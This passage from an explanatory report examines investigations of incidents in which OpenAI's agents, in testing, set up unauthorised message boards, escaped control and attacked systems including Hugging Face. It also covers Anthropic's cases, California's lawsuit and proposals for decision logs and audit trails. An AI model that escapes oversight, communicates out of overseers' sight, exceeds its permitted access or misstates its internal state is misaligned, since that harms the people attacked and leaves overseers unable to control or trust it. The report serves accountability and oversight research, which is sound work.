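Anthropic also looked for a cause in the model's training but did not find a definitive one. It had more to work with than METR had at OpenAI, including the ability to rerun the models, and this allowed it to correct its first account. That work started from the transcript. Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its tests of activations gave only weak evidence that some of the model's statements differed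 from its internal state.

### Who set the terms of the investigation

OpenAI chose the period that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. The two organisations agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked for about whether the design of the exercises had contributed to the behaviour. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were OpenAI's safeguards and its plans for preventing a recurrence.

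OpenAI could also remove any non-public information other than the general terms of the engagement. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the published version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states that, except where it says otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. It stands by its conclusions, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how it drafted and redacted the report.

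METR had called for much wider access in July, before its visits began. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the proposal. Outside researchers would lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents. They would ask what motives drove an agent, whether particular training runs had reinforced those motives, and whether the developer's fix would address the cause. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

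| What METR called for | What it had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, almost all from one week |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing; training was out of scope |

Anthropic has since signed an agreement that comes closer to the proposal. METR gets at least eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and interviews with employees, who may share confidential information. Before the investigation began, while assembling transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that its first search had missed.

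Both companies gave METR access voluntarily. METR could only request access, whereas the crash investigators in Tempe could subpoena Uber. Both METR and the crash investigators could publish a judgement, but neither could punish the companies involved.

### California's lawsuit

State attorneys general do have legal powers. On 24 August, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI. California served its own subpoena on 30 September, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

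California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of breaking the state's law on unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. Bonta argues that talk of "rogue" AI is a distraction and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

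According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state wants court orders to stop the practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, and US$2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair practices law. OpenAI replied that it has made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The company also objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

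The case is at an early stage. The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that Bonta was still presenting it to the public in his weekly newsletter in late November. By early December there was no news of a ruling, so the figures of 80 and 27 are allegations that a court has yet to examine.

The agents' reasoning may help Bonta show how the models behaved, but his main argument is about what OpenAI knew and chose to do. He could make much of that argument without settling whether the agents were looking for answers or for information about the scoring. If the case goes to trial, records of human decisions are likely to matter more than the agents' reasoning.

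### Recording who approved what

METR's timeline includes one such decision. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents caused an outage in an internal service, and a security investigation began the next day. On 6 July OpenAI replaced the service, which erased the messages agents had left there. On 7 July, METR writes, OpenAI "gave approval to restart experiments". By the next day the agents had started a new message board. METR can date many of the agents' actions to within about an hour, but it doesn't say who approved the restart or why, because OpenAI's safeguards were outside its remit.

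Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose that AI developers keep a record of every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that agents carry out. For the restart on 7 July, such a record would answer five questions:

- Who supplied the evidence that it was safe to continue?
- Did anyone object beforehand, and what did they say?
- Who made the decision?
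- Could someone still stop the agents and undo the effects?
- What happened afterwards?

If the person in charge overruled a warning, the public summary would name them. The names of those who objected would go only to an outside supervisor, so that junior staff could object without harming their careers. The supervisor could stop a project. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want companies to publish how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of projects stopped.

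They recognise two ways this could fail. A company could log objections after the decision, too late to affect it. Or the record could lead to nothing, providing an explanation without accountability. They also want reviews to judge whether a decision was reasonable at the time rather than how it turned out. Otherwise managers may behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients.

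Naming one person could still make them a scapegoat, as Elish's account of human operators suggests. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by keeping the wider chain of evidence and objections alongside the name. This protection would depend largely on a court or regulator reading the whole chain.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a dated log that links each model version, dataset and change of settings to the people who approved it, and makes later tampering detectable. The log also records waivers, which are approved exceptions to a rule. It covers the whole life of a model, and several organisations can contribute to it.

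Their first example is a bank's chatbot that recommends an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank would need version records, which Jankov and Piernot say companies often fail to keep, and the names of the people who approved the chatbot's version and settings. Ojewale and colleagues have published working software for keeping such records, but their examples are invented, so they do not show whether staff would record their reasons candidly.

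The log would have to be stored where agents like OpenAI's could not change it, and someone with enough time and authority to act would have to read it. For days before the attack, OpenAI's agents had left readable evidence of what they were doing, but the company learned of the break-in from Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that each developer publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check one.
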